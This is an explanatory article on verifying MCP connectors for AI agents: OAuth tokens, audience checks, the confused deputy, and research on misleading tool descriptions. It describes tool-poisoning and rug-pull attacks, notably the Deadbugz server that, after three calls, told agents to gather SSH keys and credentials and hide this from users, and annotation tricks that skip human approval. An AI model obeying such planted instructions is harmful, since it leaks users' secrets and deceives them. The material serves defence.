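# Validating connectors for AI agents: caller identity, token audience and granted scope

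## Background: what happens when an AI agent calls a tool through a connector

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools, for instance to search a mailbox or change a file. A connector is a program that gives an agent tools for using an outside service. Developers usually build connectors with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 and its competitors have since adopted. Any assistant that supports MCP can use any connector that supports it, including one from an operator unknown to both the user and the assistant's maker. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the directory for Claude, the company's assistant, listed more than 950 connectors in July 2026. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly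 downloads of the main software kits for building on the protocol, but automated builds inflate that figure, so it is a poor guide to the number of users.

An agent that uses a connector gives it data and often the power to act on someone's behalf. Whoever runs the agent or the connector therefore needs to establish which connector it is, who is calling, which service the caller's credential is for, what the credential permits, and which service will ultimately do the work. MCP relies mainly on OAuth for this. OAuth is the framework behind the web page where a user lets one application use their account at another without sharing the password.

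### The parties to a call

Suppose Ana keeps her notes in an online service, and her AI assistant reaches them through a connector at `https://notes.example/mcp`. A single request involves seven parties.

| Party | In Ana's case | Part in the call |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ana | Owns the notes, signs in, gives consent |
| Host | The assistant application | Runs the model, keeps the conversation, enforces consent |
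| Model | The language model inside the assistant | Generates the request to call a tool |
| Client | The component of the assistant that talks to the notes connector | Sends requests and tokens |
| Connector | `https://notes.example/mcp` | Offers tools and checks each token |
| Authorization server | `https://login.example` | Signs Ana in, asks for her consent, issues tokens |
| Downstream service | `https://files.example/api` | Stores the files that hold the notes |

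The model only produces text, some of it in the form of a tool call. Ordinary code in the host reads that text, applies any approval rules the host has, and passes the call to the client, which holds the token. The model doesn't need to see the token, and a well-built host prevents the model from accessing it.

Ana has also added a travel planner, a connector at `https://trips.example/mcp` whose operator is hostile. The host runs a separate client for it. In the Model Context Protocol architecture, each client communicates with exactly one connector, the full conversation stays with the host, and no connector should be able to see into another. These boundaries limit what trips.example receives, but they restrict what it sends much less, because its tool descriptions and results go to the same model that can call the notes connector.

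Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what they may do. When login.example checks Ana's password, it authenticates her. When she agrees that the assistant may read her notes, she authorizes the assistant. Either can happen without the other. For example, login.example may have identified Ana even though she has no right to read a colleague's notebook, while a shared password on a team's notebook gives a right to read it without identifying anyone. In HTTP, the web's protocol, status code 401 is named "Unauthorized" but signals an authentication failure, meaning that the request had no valid token. Code 403, "Forbidden", means that the token is valid but does not permit the request.

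### From refusal to result

Ana asks her assistant to find her notes about Lisbon. The model generates a call to a tool, `search_notes`, and the client sends it to the notes connector. The client has no token yet, so the connector refuses, and its refusal includes directions:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://notes.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
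  scope="notes:read"
```

The `scope` value is the permission that this request needs. The other value is the address of a short document about the connector, called its protected resource metadata. The client fetches that document and finds `https://login.example` in the field for authorization servers. It then fetches a second document from login.example, which lists the addresses for sign-in and for tokens and the available security features. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, praises this arrangement because the two fetches replace a configuration file and a person pasting in a secret. But the connector's own document specifies the authorization server, and trips.example can publish a document that is just as well formed, so the lookup gives the client no reason to trust the server it finds.

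The client also needs an identifier that login.example will accept. Ana's assistant uses the address of a public document about itself, `https://assistant.example/client.json`, which is one of three methods that MCP allows. It then opens Ana's browser at the sign-in page with a request like this one (line breaks added, special characters left readable):

```
https://login.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
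  &client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=https://assistant.example/callback
  &scope=notes:read
  &resource=https://notes.example/mcp
  &state=Zk81vQ...
  &code_challenge=E9Melh...
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

After Ana signs in, a consent page shows her which application is requesting access and to what. When she agrees, login.example sends her browser back to the assistant with a short-lived authorization code, which the client exchanges for a token. The code passes through the browser, where it may end up in a history file or a log, but the token goes directly from login.example to the client. Three of the values in the request protect the code on its way.

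`redirect_uri` is the redirect address, where login.example sends the browser with the code. If an attacker could choose this address, they would receive the code. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires authorization servers to check that the address in each request exactly matches one the client registered. Every redirect address must also either use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, or point to the user's own machine.

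`state` is a random value that login.example returns unchanged along with the code. The client should discard any result where the value is missing or different. Without this check, a sign-in that someone else started could finish in Ana's assistant, and her next notes might go into that person's account.

`code_challenge` belongs to PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange. Before opening the browser the client makes up a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it. It sends only a fingerprint of the verifier:

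`code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier))`

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the challenge to the verifier. login.example stores the challenge with the code. When the client redeems the code, it sends the verifier, and login.example hashes it and issues a token only if the result matches the stored challenge. Someone who has copied the code out of a log can't redeem it without the verifier. MCP requires PKCE, and a client must stop if the authorization server's metadata does not list support for it. PKCE only ties a code to the program that began the request, so a hostile program that begins its own request will pass the check.

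The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol added another check at this point. Under the current rules, the client records the issuer, here `https://login.example`, before it opens the browser. If the response containing the code also includes an issuer, the client must compare the two values character by character before it sends the code anywhere. Ana's assistant uses several authorization servers, since trips.example has one too, and the comparison keeps it from sending a code from login.example to a different server.

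The client now sends login.example the code, the verifier and, once more, the address of the notes connector as the `resource`. It gets back an access token, sometimes with a refresh token for obtaining new ones later. Then it repeats the call that failed. In outline:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: notes.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
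Mcp-Name: search_notes

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"search_notes","arguments":{"q":"Lisbon"},
 "_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
   {"name":"anas-assistant","version":"1.0"}}}}
```

The request identifies the caller in two places, but the token is more reliable than `clientInfo`. The client fills in `clientInfo` itself and could put any name there, while the token comes from login.example and the connector can verify it. "Bearer" means that the token works for whoever holds it, so the client may send it only in this header and never in a web address.

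After checking the token, the connector still has to get the files from files.example, which has its own access rules, so the connector needs another credential there. It may not forward Ana's token, because MCP forbids connectors to pass on tokens they receive from clients. One question from Ana therefore leads to two requests, one from the assistant to the connector and one from the connector to files.example. Each request has its own credential, and files.example may receive little or no information about Ana. The result comes back through the connector and the client to the host, which adds it to the model's conversation.

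Ana doesn't need to sign in again for later searches until the token expires, but the client must still send the token with every request. If the model generates a call that edits a note, the connector should answer with 403 and the name of the missing permission, such as `notes:write`. The client can then go back to login.example and ask Ana to grant it.

### What the token contains

MCP does not prescribe a format for access tokens. Many authorization servers issue JSON Web Tokens, which have three parts: a header that identifies the signing method and key, a payload of named fields, and a signature. The encoding of the payload is no secret, so anyone who holds the token can read it. Ana's looks like this:

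```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://notes.example/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "scope": "notes:read",
  "exp": 1796119200
}
```

| Field | Meaning | In Ana's token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer: the authorization server that created the token | login.example |
| `sub` | Subject: the user on whose behalf the client calls | Ana's account number at login.example |
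| `aud` | Audience: the service the token is for | The notes connector, and no other service |
| `client_id` | The application that obtained the token | Ana's assistant |
| `scope` | The permissions that come with the token | Reading notes, not changing them |
| `exp` | Expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |

*RFC 9068*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for access tokens of this kind, requires each token to include `iss`, `exp`, `aud` and `sub`. It recommends that `sub` identify the user if one took part in the sign-in, and the software if none did, as with a program that runs unattended at night. A connector therefore cannot assume that every subject is a person.

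The connector must check the token's signature before relying on any of these fields, because anybody can write `https://login.example` into a token. Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026) explains that the header identifies which of the issuer's published keys to use. The connector must get that key from an issuer it already trusts. If it took its list of trusted issuers from the token, it would accept a forgery from anyone able to publish a key. Some authorization servers instead issue opaque tokens, which are random strings with nothing to decode, so the connector has to query the authorization server to find out what the string stands for.

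The token has no field for a particular note, for the tool, or for the sentence that led the model to call it. It records that Ana let the assistant read her notes until ten o'clock, but it doesn't show whether she wanted this search. The connector's own code has to check whether she may open a particular notebook.

### The confused deputy

Much of the trouble with connectors comes from programs that hold more authority than the people who use them. Security engineers call the classic form of this problem the "confused deputy," after a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) sets the story at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

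The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file in SYSX and gave it a licence to write in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

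The code that wrote to a file of the customer's choosing was correct until the compiler got its licence. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. Checking for the name of the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and banning writes to the whole directory would block customers with a legitimate reason to write there. The rules for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the customer and the company, and it could not indicate which one it was using for a given file.

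His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the company would give it another for the statistics file. The compiler would then not need to use the company's authority on a file named by a customer.

The notes connector is in the compiler's position. It may well hold a credential for files.example that opens every customer's files, and the tool call names the file to open. If the connector opens that file without checking that the caller may have it, it repeats the mistake at Tymshare. An access token provides only part of Hardy's remedy. Its `aud` claim ties authority to a service, but the choice of file still travels separately, as model-generated text. The current Model Context Protocol security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a more specific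 failure, in which a connector reuses one application's user consent for another application because it keeps no record of consent for each. Ana's assistant can be a confused deputy too, since it holds her token for the notes while it reads text from trips.example.

### How MCP acquired its rules

The first version of MCP left authentication and authorization out of its core specification and let clients and connectors negotiate their own methods (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024). The March 2025 revision added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates OAuth 2.0 and later security advice (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In that revision's example, the connector acts as its own authorization server.

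Three months later, in June 2025, they separated the two roles. A connector became an OAuth resource server, which accepts tokens but need not issue them, and it had to check that each token was intended for it. Clients had to name the intended service whenever they requested a token, because otherwise a malicious connector could obtain tokens meant for other services (Model Context Protocol, 2025, change list). In November 2025 they added client metadata documents of the kind Ana's assistant uses, and refusals that name the missing permission.

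The July 2026 revision introduced the issuer comparison and bound a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. It also removed protocol sessions. Previously, a connector could issue a session ID at the start and use it to recognise later requests, which tempted developers to treat the ID as proof of identity. Each request is now self-contained. A connector that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished order, gives the model a handle to pass back, and it must not treat possession of the handle as authentication.

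Connectors take time to adopt a new MCP revision. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is That Allowed? Authentication and Authorization in Model Context Protocol* (2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November 2025 one. In September, WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in services and so has an interest in the matter, reported that many implementations still omitted both the `resource` parameter and the audience check, fifteen months after MCP had made them compulsory.

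Authorization is optional in MCP, so an operator can put a connector on the public internet with no sign-in and still comply, and many do. The OAuth rules also apply only to connectors that a client reaches over HTTP. A local connector runs on the user's own computer, where the host starts it as a process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio). This exchange involves no 401 response or consent page. Under the specification, a local connector should not use the OAuth flow and should instead take its credentials from its environment, typically an API key that the user has pasted into a settings file. Such a key rarely identifies a subject or an audience. Its access is whatever the service granted when the user created it, and any program that can read the settings file can use it.

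## Why a connector's description is not evidence that it can be trusted

Ana's sign-in came after a decision that OAuth does not cover: whether to add the notes connector at all. At that point she and her assistant have little to go on except text, and the connector supplies the text. When the client requests the list of tools, it gets back entries like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "search_notes",
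  "description": "Searches the user's notes and returns matching passages.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "q": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["q"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The host passes the name, the description and the input schema (the arguments that the tool accepts) to the model. The code that runs when the model calls `search_notes` stays on the operator's machine. Suppose that someone else now sets up a server at `https://notes-sync.example/mcp`. It returns the same entry, byte for byte, and runs the same search, but it also keeps a copy of every note it handles. The case against relying on the entry has four premises:

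1. The model picks tools by their names, input schemas and descriptions, and cannot see the code behind them.
2. The connector's operator writes all three, and the operator is the party whose honesty is in question.
3. The operator of a hostile connector can send the same text as an honest one.
4. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

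If these premises hold, Ana cannot tell from the text which of the two servers she has found, however clear and professional it is. Premise 3 is about what an operator can do, and copying may be rare in practice. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 packaged servers at random from a census of 24,135 and found no near-identical tool descriptions by different authors. But a sample of that size was very unlikely to find any, because the chance of drawing both a given original and its copy is below one in 3,000, and fewer than half of the servers drawn completed the handshake that opens a connection.

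A number makes the point about evidence clearer. Say that 1% of the connectors Ana might pick are hostile, and that all of them, honest and hostile, show the same text. Let *p* be the probability that a connector shows it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a connector is hostile, once she has read the text, is:

`P(hostile | text) = (0.01 × p) / (0.01 × p + 0.99 × p) = 0.01`

Reading a connector's description changes the estimated probability that it is hostile only if honest and hostile operators write differently. If ten of 1,000 candidates are hostile and both groups are equally likely to write a given description, that probability is 1% before and after reading it. An instruction to hide something from the user is a good reason to reject a connector, but the absence of one is a weak reason to accept it, because any attacker can leave the instruction out.

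Asking the assistant doesn't help either. If Ana types "is this the official notes connector?", the model generates its answer from the same entry, perhaps with knowledge from training that the notes company exists and publishes a connector. None of that shows which server is at the other end, so the model would give the same answer for a genuine server and an impostor with the same entry. The connector's name for itself doesn't settle the matter either. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page on the subject, warns that these names are not guaranteed to be unique and that clients should not rely on them to tell servers apart. The host does have one fact that the connector's text cannot change, the web address the host connects to.

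### How often descriptions and code disagree

Descriptions are often wrong even where nobody is attacking. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often. They treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C), in which D is everything the model can see (name, schema and description) and C is the code. Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, each in a claimed and an actual version. A tool is inconsistent when:

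`DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)`

A tool's functionality has to match its description exactly, so a tool that does less than described also fails. A tool fails on side effects only if its code has some that the description leaves out. Shi and colleagues divide the failures into seven subtypes and illustrate them with variations on a tool described as "Search local files by name."

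| Subtype | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act | The code searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed functionality | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim | The description covers local and cloud files; the code searches only local ones |
| Misclaimed functionality | Φ_claim ∩ Φ_act = ∅ | The code deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description fits no single Φ_claim | The description is only "Process local files" |
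| Resource overconsumption | An undisclosed effect costs more than a threshold τ | The code indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | An undisclosed effect changes something lasting | The code opens the folder's permissions to every user |
| Data leakage | An undisclosed effect sends sensitive data outside | The code uploads the search query |

DCIChecker works in two stages. It first reads the source code, without running it, and collects each tool's description, the function that the tool starts, helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the code in two separate prompts, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers agree, including on the subtype, DCIChecker accepts them. If not, it uses a third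 prompt to weigh the two sets of reasons.

Asking the model both questions matters because its answer depended heavily on the wording. On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, the "consistent?" prompt alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The "inconsistent?" prompt alone found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. With both prompts and the tie-break, 96% of the flagged tools really were inconsistent.

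The researchers also report that the combined method found 97% of the mismatches, but that figure overstates its performance. Half of the 400 tools tested were ones DCIChecker had flagged and half were ones it had passed, whereas in the full collection passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. Five of the 200 passed tools had mismatches. At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 mismatched tools in the whole collection and found about 83%. Five is a small number to extrapolate from, but the true number of mismatches is probably higher than the published one.

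The collection consisted of 2,214 open-source Python servers from public marketplaces, with 19,200 tools. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. The program compared the descriptions and code of the other 17,030 and flagged 1,907, or 11.2% of the tools compared and 9.93% of all tools. The flagged tools were spread over 775 servers, 35% of the total, but 183 servers, each with three or more flagged tools, accounted for 60% of the cases. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35% of cases, and Shi and colleagues suspect that many developers describe features they intended to build but never did. Undisclosed side effects made up about a quarter of cases.

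A connector's description can describe a safeguard that its code lacks. According to its description, a tool for submitting orders to an exchange called MAX requires the user's explicit approval in a confirmation prompt before it executes, but its code submits the order immediately. The tool's author may have expected the host application to show the prompt, but most hosts would not have done so. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits and found that 32 have no approval step for ordinary tool calls.

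The other tool's description reads "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (recognition of text in images), but its code uploads the file to an outside service. Someone could have written the description in good faith, since "local" may refer only to where the file is stored. A model choosing a tool for a confidential contract would still assume that the file stays on the user's machine.

Most descriptions did pass, so a description is some evidence of what a tool does. If Ana picks an open-source tool at random and its description mentions searching, the tool will probably search. But someone who copies a description copies the accurate parts too, and `notes-sync.example` really does search notes. The pass rate across tools also gives little assurance to someone who uses several servers. If Ana picked five servers at random from this collection, the chance that at least one had a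 misdescribed tool would be about 88%.

Shi and colleagues could compare descriptions only with published code, which they did not run. They therefore could not check the connectors that pose the greatest risk, which are remote ones whose operators keep the code private.

### Annotations are descriptions too

MCP operators can attach machine-readable labels called annotations to a tool. `readOnlyHint` means that the tool changes nothing, `destructiveHint` that its changes may destroy something, `idempotentHint` that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and `openWorldHint` that the tool deals with outside parties. The operator fills in these labels, just like the description, and no component of MCP compares them with the code, so they are no better evidence than the description, even though they look like settings.

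In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers recall that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The designers decided to call every annotation a hint and to require clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers acknowledge that a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and still delete files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference documentation for one of the official software kits, applies the same caution to a tool's display title. The hints are therefore useful only to a client that already has some other reason to trust the server.

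The defaults make things slightly worse. Treating a tool with no annotations as one that may destroy data is prudent, but it puts more suspicion on an honest operator who leaves the fields blank than on a dishonest one who fills them in. Afsar found no annotations on 58.8% of the tools in the random sample. If every hostile tool had a full set of annotations and honest tools had one at the rate in that sample, finding a full set would raise the estimated probability that a tool is hostile from 1% to about 2.4%.

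Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found that 74% of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry had at least one annotation. A single publisher, which fills in all four annotation fields on every tool, accounted for 45% of the tools. Without that publisher, the annotated share drops to 52.8%. Much of this labelling comes from a template and so gives little information about the particular tool.

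Some hosts still use a tool's annotations to decide whether to ask the user before a call. Yao and colleagues found that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, asks unless the annotations mark the tool as non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed system. The code editor VS Code asks by default but skips tools marked read-only. In both, a connector's operator can prevent the prompt by setting one or two annotations.

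Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 popular applications and found that in 60.7% of pairs the tool would run without any enforced human approval. If every application required approval for all tools except those annotated as safe, the figure would fall to 5.4%. This rule is sensible if servers are honest, as they assume. But the remaining 5.4% of pairs involve destructive tools annotated as safe, and a hostile operator would annotate its tools the same way to avoid the approval step.

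A host can still make some use of annotations from a server it doesn't trust if it acts only on the unfavourable ones. When the server marks a tool as destructive, the host asks the user, and if the label is wrong, the user answers one unnecessary question. When the server marks a tool as read-only, the host ignores the label and asks whenever it would have asked without it.

### Text that gives orders, and text that changes

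Shi and colleagues are concerned with whether a description is true. In tool poisoning, the description contains instructions for the model. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a survey of threats to MCP, includes the case where the instructions use characters that a human reviewer can't see. A poisoned tool's code may do exactly what its description states, so comparing the two would reveal no mismatch. The attack can work even if Ana never uses the tool, because its description enters the model's context as soon as the host loads the list. If the description of a hotel search from trips.example included an order to copy her notes into the search box, the call to the notes connector would come from her own assistant, with her valid token. The host lacks a check that treats text from a connector as data that can't authorise anything.

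Either problem can appear after Ana approves a connector. In what security researchers call a "rug pull", an operator behaves well until people rely on the connector, then changes its description, its code or both. The current specification allows the list of tools to change, and it recommends but does not require that servers notify clients of a change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats published in March, adds that MCP has no integrity check on tool definitions and that clients did not alert users when a definition changed.

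A server can change its tool descriptions after a client has started using it, as happened in the Deadbugz campaign of August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), the original report from Pillar Security, describes a server called productivity-suite with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls and returned ordinary descriptions up to the third call. After that, the tool list contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and shell history, and to conceal this from the user. Pillar's researchers triggered the change with harmless text requests and matched the responses to the server's public source code.

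The delivery was less sophisticated. Over 74 minutes on 10 August, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests (proposed code changes) to unrelated projects. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden local script, and two were submissions to directories. When Pillar reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were open, and none had been merged through GitHub's normal process. The report documents an attempt and a working mechanism, but no victim.

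The three-call threshold was meant to defeat inspection. Anyone who connected, read the descriptions and perhaps tried each tool once would have seen nothing wrong. Trofimov and Novikov's census requested tool lists and called no tools, so it would have recorded only the harmless version of a server built this way. The July 2026 specification forbids a server's tool list from varying as a side effect of other requests. A client that notices a violation has good grounds to disconnect, but the rule does not stop an operator who ignores it.

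Fogel's advice to the makers of clients is to record a fingerprint of each tool definition when the user approves a connector, and to ask again if it changes. A fingerprint here is a hash, like the one in the PKCE challenge:

`fingerprint = SHA-256(name, description, inputSchema, annotations)`

A client should fingerprint each tool separately, hashing its fields in a fixed order. The specification lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions, so a single hash over the whole list would trigger an alarm as soon as Ana granted permission to edit notes. Deadbugz also returned its instructions through prompts, which are templates that a connector can offer alongside tools, so a client needs to fingerprint those too.

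The drawback is frequent approval requests, because honest connectors change often too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with such changes, collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers, about 18 each. Not every version alters a definition, but a user who has to approve every reworded sentence will soon approve without reading. A host could reduce the load by showing only the differences and holding back only the changed tool.

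A fingerprint of a connector's description can't detect a change made only in the code. The postmark-mcp package, which let AI assistants send email through a service called Postmark, changed in this way. BeyondMachines' *First Malicious MCP Server Discovered Stealing Data from AI Powered Email Systems* recounts how its developer published 15 honest versions over several months before adding a single malicious line, which made the package secretly copy outgoing mail. Until then the description had been true, and users had months of good experience to confirm it. According to Fogel's report, the package was a counterfeit. The security firm Koi Security found it in 2025, when it had about 1,500 downloads a week, as ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reported.

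### What audits, signatures and registries establish

An audit of the source code is much better evidence than a description. Anyone who had read the Deadbugz source would have found the counter, however few calls they made to the live server. But an audit covers only the code that the auditor read. When a connector runs remotely, Ana's client receives only its responses, and the operator can publish one program and run another, or replace the audited program an hour after the audit. About half of the 18,688 servers that Trofimov and Novikov found in the registry had a remote address. Large studies of source code have the same limit. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tests servers on the open internet, points out that an earlier project examined 39,884 code repositories without testing any deployed server.

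Signatures and hashes tie an audit to a particular file. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key released exactly these bytes. With hash pinning, an installer accepts only a file whose hash matches a recorded one, such as the hash of the version the auditor read. This is strong protection for a local connector. A team that had pinned one of the 15 clean versions of postmark-mcp would not have received the malicious line. The pin should also cover the other packages the connector loads, since a change in one of them can also alter its behaviour. Someone has to review each new version before moving the pin, and if nobody does, security fixes will never arrive.

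None of this applies to a remote connector, because the client has no file to hash. The client can pin the text of the tool definitions and verify a signature on it, which shows who signed the text. The operator of `notes-sync.example` could sign its copied definitions with its own key, and the signature would be valid. Some cloud hardware can sign a measurement of the program it has loaded, which would be evidence about the running code, but an MCP tool listing has no field for it.

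A model can sometimes spot a poisoned description, and scanning for them takes little effort and is worth doing. If a scanner flagged 60% of hostile connectors and 1% of honest ones, a clean result would cut the estimated chance that a connector is hostile from 1% to about 0.4%. But the 60% detection rate depends on attackers leaving something to find, and an attacker can run the same scanner and edit the text until it passes. If hostile connectors copy honest descriptions verbatim, the scanner has no basis for telling them apart, and a clean result leaves the estimate at 1%.

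Shi and colleagues confirmed by hand that 197 real tools had descriptions inconsistent with their code. Agent Scan, a security scanner for agents and MCP servers, flagged 50 of them, and MCP-Shield flagged 21. Neither scanner was built to find this kind of fault, and the test set came from DCIChecker's own output, which favours DCIChecker in the comparison. But even a model that was given the code and asked whether the description matched it missed more than half of the mismatches. A model in a conversation with Ana has less information because it sees only the description.

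The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of connectors, still in preview, whose operators verify only that a publisher is entitled to the name it uses. Names follow the pattern `com.example/server` or `io.github.username/server`, and according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a publisher has to prove control of the domain or GitHub account before using the name. The registry accepts closed-source and remote servers, and it leaves code scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that use its data. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* describes the catalogue as "quite permissive": the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all. Under Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025), they guarantee neither the accuracy nor the safety of the entries.

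A marketplace may also review connectors, and a careful reviewer will catch careless attackers. But the review describes the connector on the day of the review, and Deadbugz was built to act harmless for about as long as a quick test lasts. Ana can rely only on the verified part of the name in a registry entry. The operator of `notes-sync.example` can copy every word of the notes connector's entry, but can't publish it under someone else's domain. The operator could still publish the copy under its own domain and pass verification, so the name is useful to Ana only if she knows which domain the notes company uses.

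## Confirming which connector and which authorization server the agent is dealing with

The verified part of a registry name is a domain, and a domain also identifies the running connector. When Ana's client connects to `https://notes.example/mcp`, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties a public key to the host name. The client checks that the certificate is for notes.example, that it has not expired, and that it was signed by a certificate authority the client trusts. The server must also prove that it has the matching private key, so an impostor can't impersonate it just by copying the certificate.

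Certificate authorities issue ordinary certificates to anyone who can show control of the domain, usually within minutes and often for free, so the operator of notes-sync.example can get one too. A valid certificate shows that the client has reached whoever controls notes.example, but not that this party has good intentions or that the domain belongs to the company where Ana has her account. She has to learn the right address from a source she already trusts, such as the company's website or an administrator at work.

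A certificate covers a host name but not the path after it. If a hosting company runs `https://hosting.example/notes/mcp` and `https://hosting.example/trips/mcp` for two customers, both connectors use the same certificate, and a client can distinguish them only by their full addresses. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client should therefore identify a connector by the most specific address it can, including the port and path where they matter.

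The address also has to remain the one Ana approved. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Mitiga demonstrated an attack in which malicious code on a user's machine replaced the connector address in the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The client then sent its tokens through the researchers' proxy, and the code restored the false address whenever the user corrected it. The certificate check doesn't detect this change, because the client checks the certificate against whatever address is in its settings. To catch it, the host would need its own record of the approved address, stored where other programs can't edit it.

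Redirects can also send a client to another address. Some versions of the MCP Python SDK, the official Python library for MCP, followed a connector's redirect to any host, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*. They forwarded custom headers, including API keys, and with some kinds of redirect they also forwarded the request body. Since 7 September 2026, according to Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the SDK follows a redirect only if the scheme, host and port stay the same, or if the redirect upgrades HTTP to HTTPS on the same host.

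A registry's check of the publisher adds little when the connector runs on the publisher's own domain, because the certificate already proves control of that domain. But if the notes company rents space at `https://hosting.example/notes/mcp`, the certificate identifies only the hosting company. A registry entry that lists this address under the notes company's verified name shows that whoever controlled the company's domain vouched for the address. A local package has no certificate, so the verified name may be its only link to a publisher.

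### The client's checks in order

Once Ana's client has the right address, its first request gets a 401 refusal that gives the location of the protected resource metadata. The connector chooses that location, and the client knows nothing about the connector. The penetration tester Felix Billières, known as Belt, found that the Python SDK fetched the document without checking where the location led and examined it only afterwards, when a hostile connector could already have made the client send a request into the user's own network. A client can prevent this by accepting only a location on the connector's own host, though it will then refuse the occasional honest operator who keeps the document elsewhere.

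For the notes connector, the document looks like this:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://notes.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example"]
}
```

RFC 9728, the standard for these documents, requires the client to compare `resource` with the address it contacted and to discard the document if they differ. If trips.example served a copy of this document and the client skipped the comparison, the client could ask login.example for a token for the notes connector and then send that token to trips.example.

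The client next picks an authorization server from the list, which may have several entries, and fetches that server's metadata. For `https://login.example`, Model Context Protocol requires the client to look first at `/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server` and then at `/.well-known/openid-configuration`, the equivalent location in OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. Some issuer URLs include a path, as in `https://login.example/tenant1`, because one login service handles many organisations on the same host. For these, the client has to try three different locations.

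```json
{
  "issuer": "https://login.example",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.example/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://login.example/token",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true
}
```

RFC 8414, which defines this second document, requires the `issuer` in it to be identical to the identifier the client used to find it. If the client looked up `https://login.example` and the document gives any other issuer, the client must not use the document. This check works because the certificate ensures that only someone who controls login.example can publish a document there. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires HTTPS for every authorization server endpoint.

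This validated issuer is the one that the client records before it opens the browser. If the server supports RFC 9207, its response to the sign-in contains its issuer, in a parameter called `iss`, next to the code. Under the July 2026 rules, the client's next step depends on the response and on what the server's metadata led it to expect:

| Metadata lists support for `iss` | `iss` in the response | What the client must do |
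|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compare it with the stored issuer |
| Yes | Absent | Reject the response |
| No | Present | Compare it with the stored issuer |
| No | Absent | Continue |

When the client compares issuers, even a trailing slash or a difference in capital letters counts as a mismatch. The client must also compare them for error responses, and if they differ, it must not show the user the error message, which could come from an attacker.

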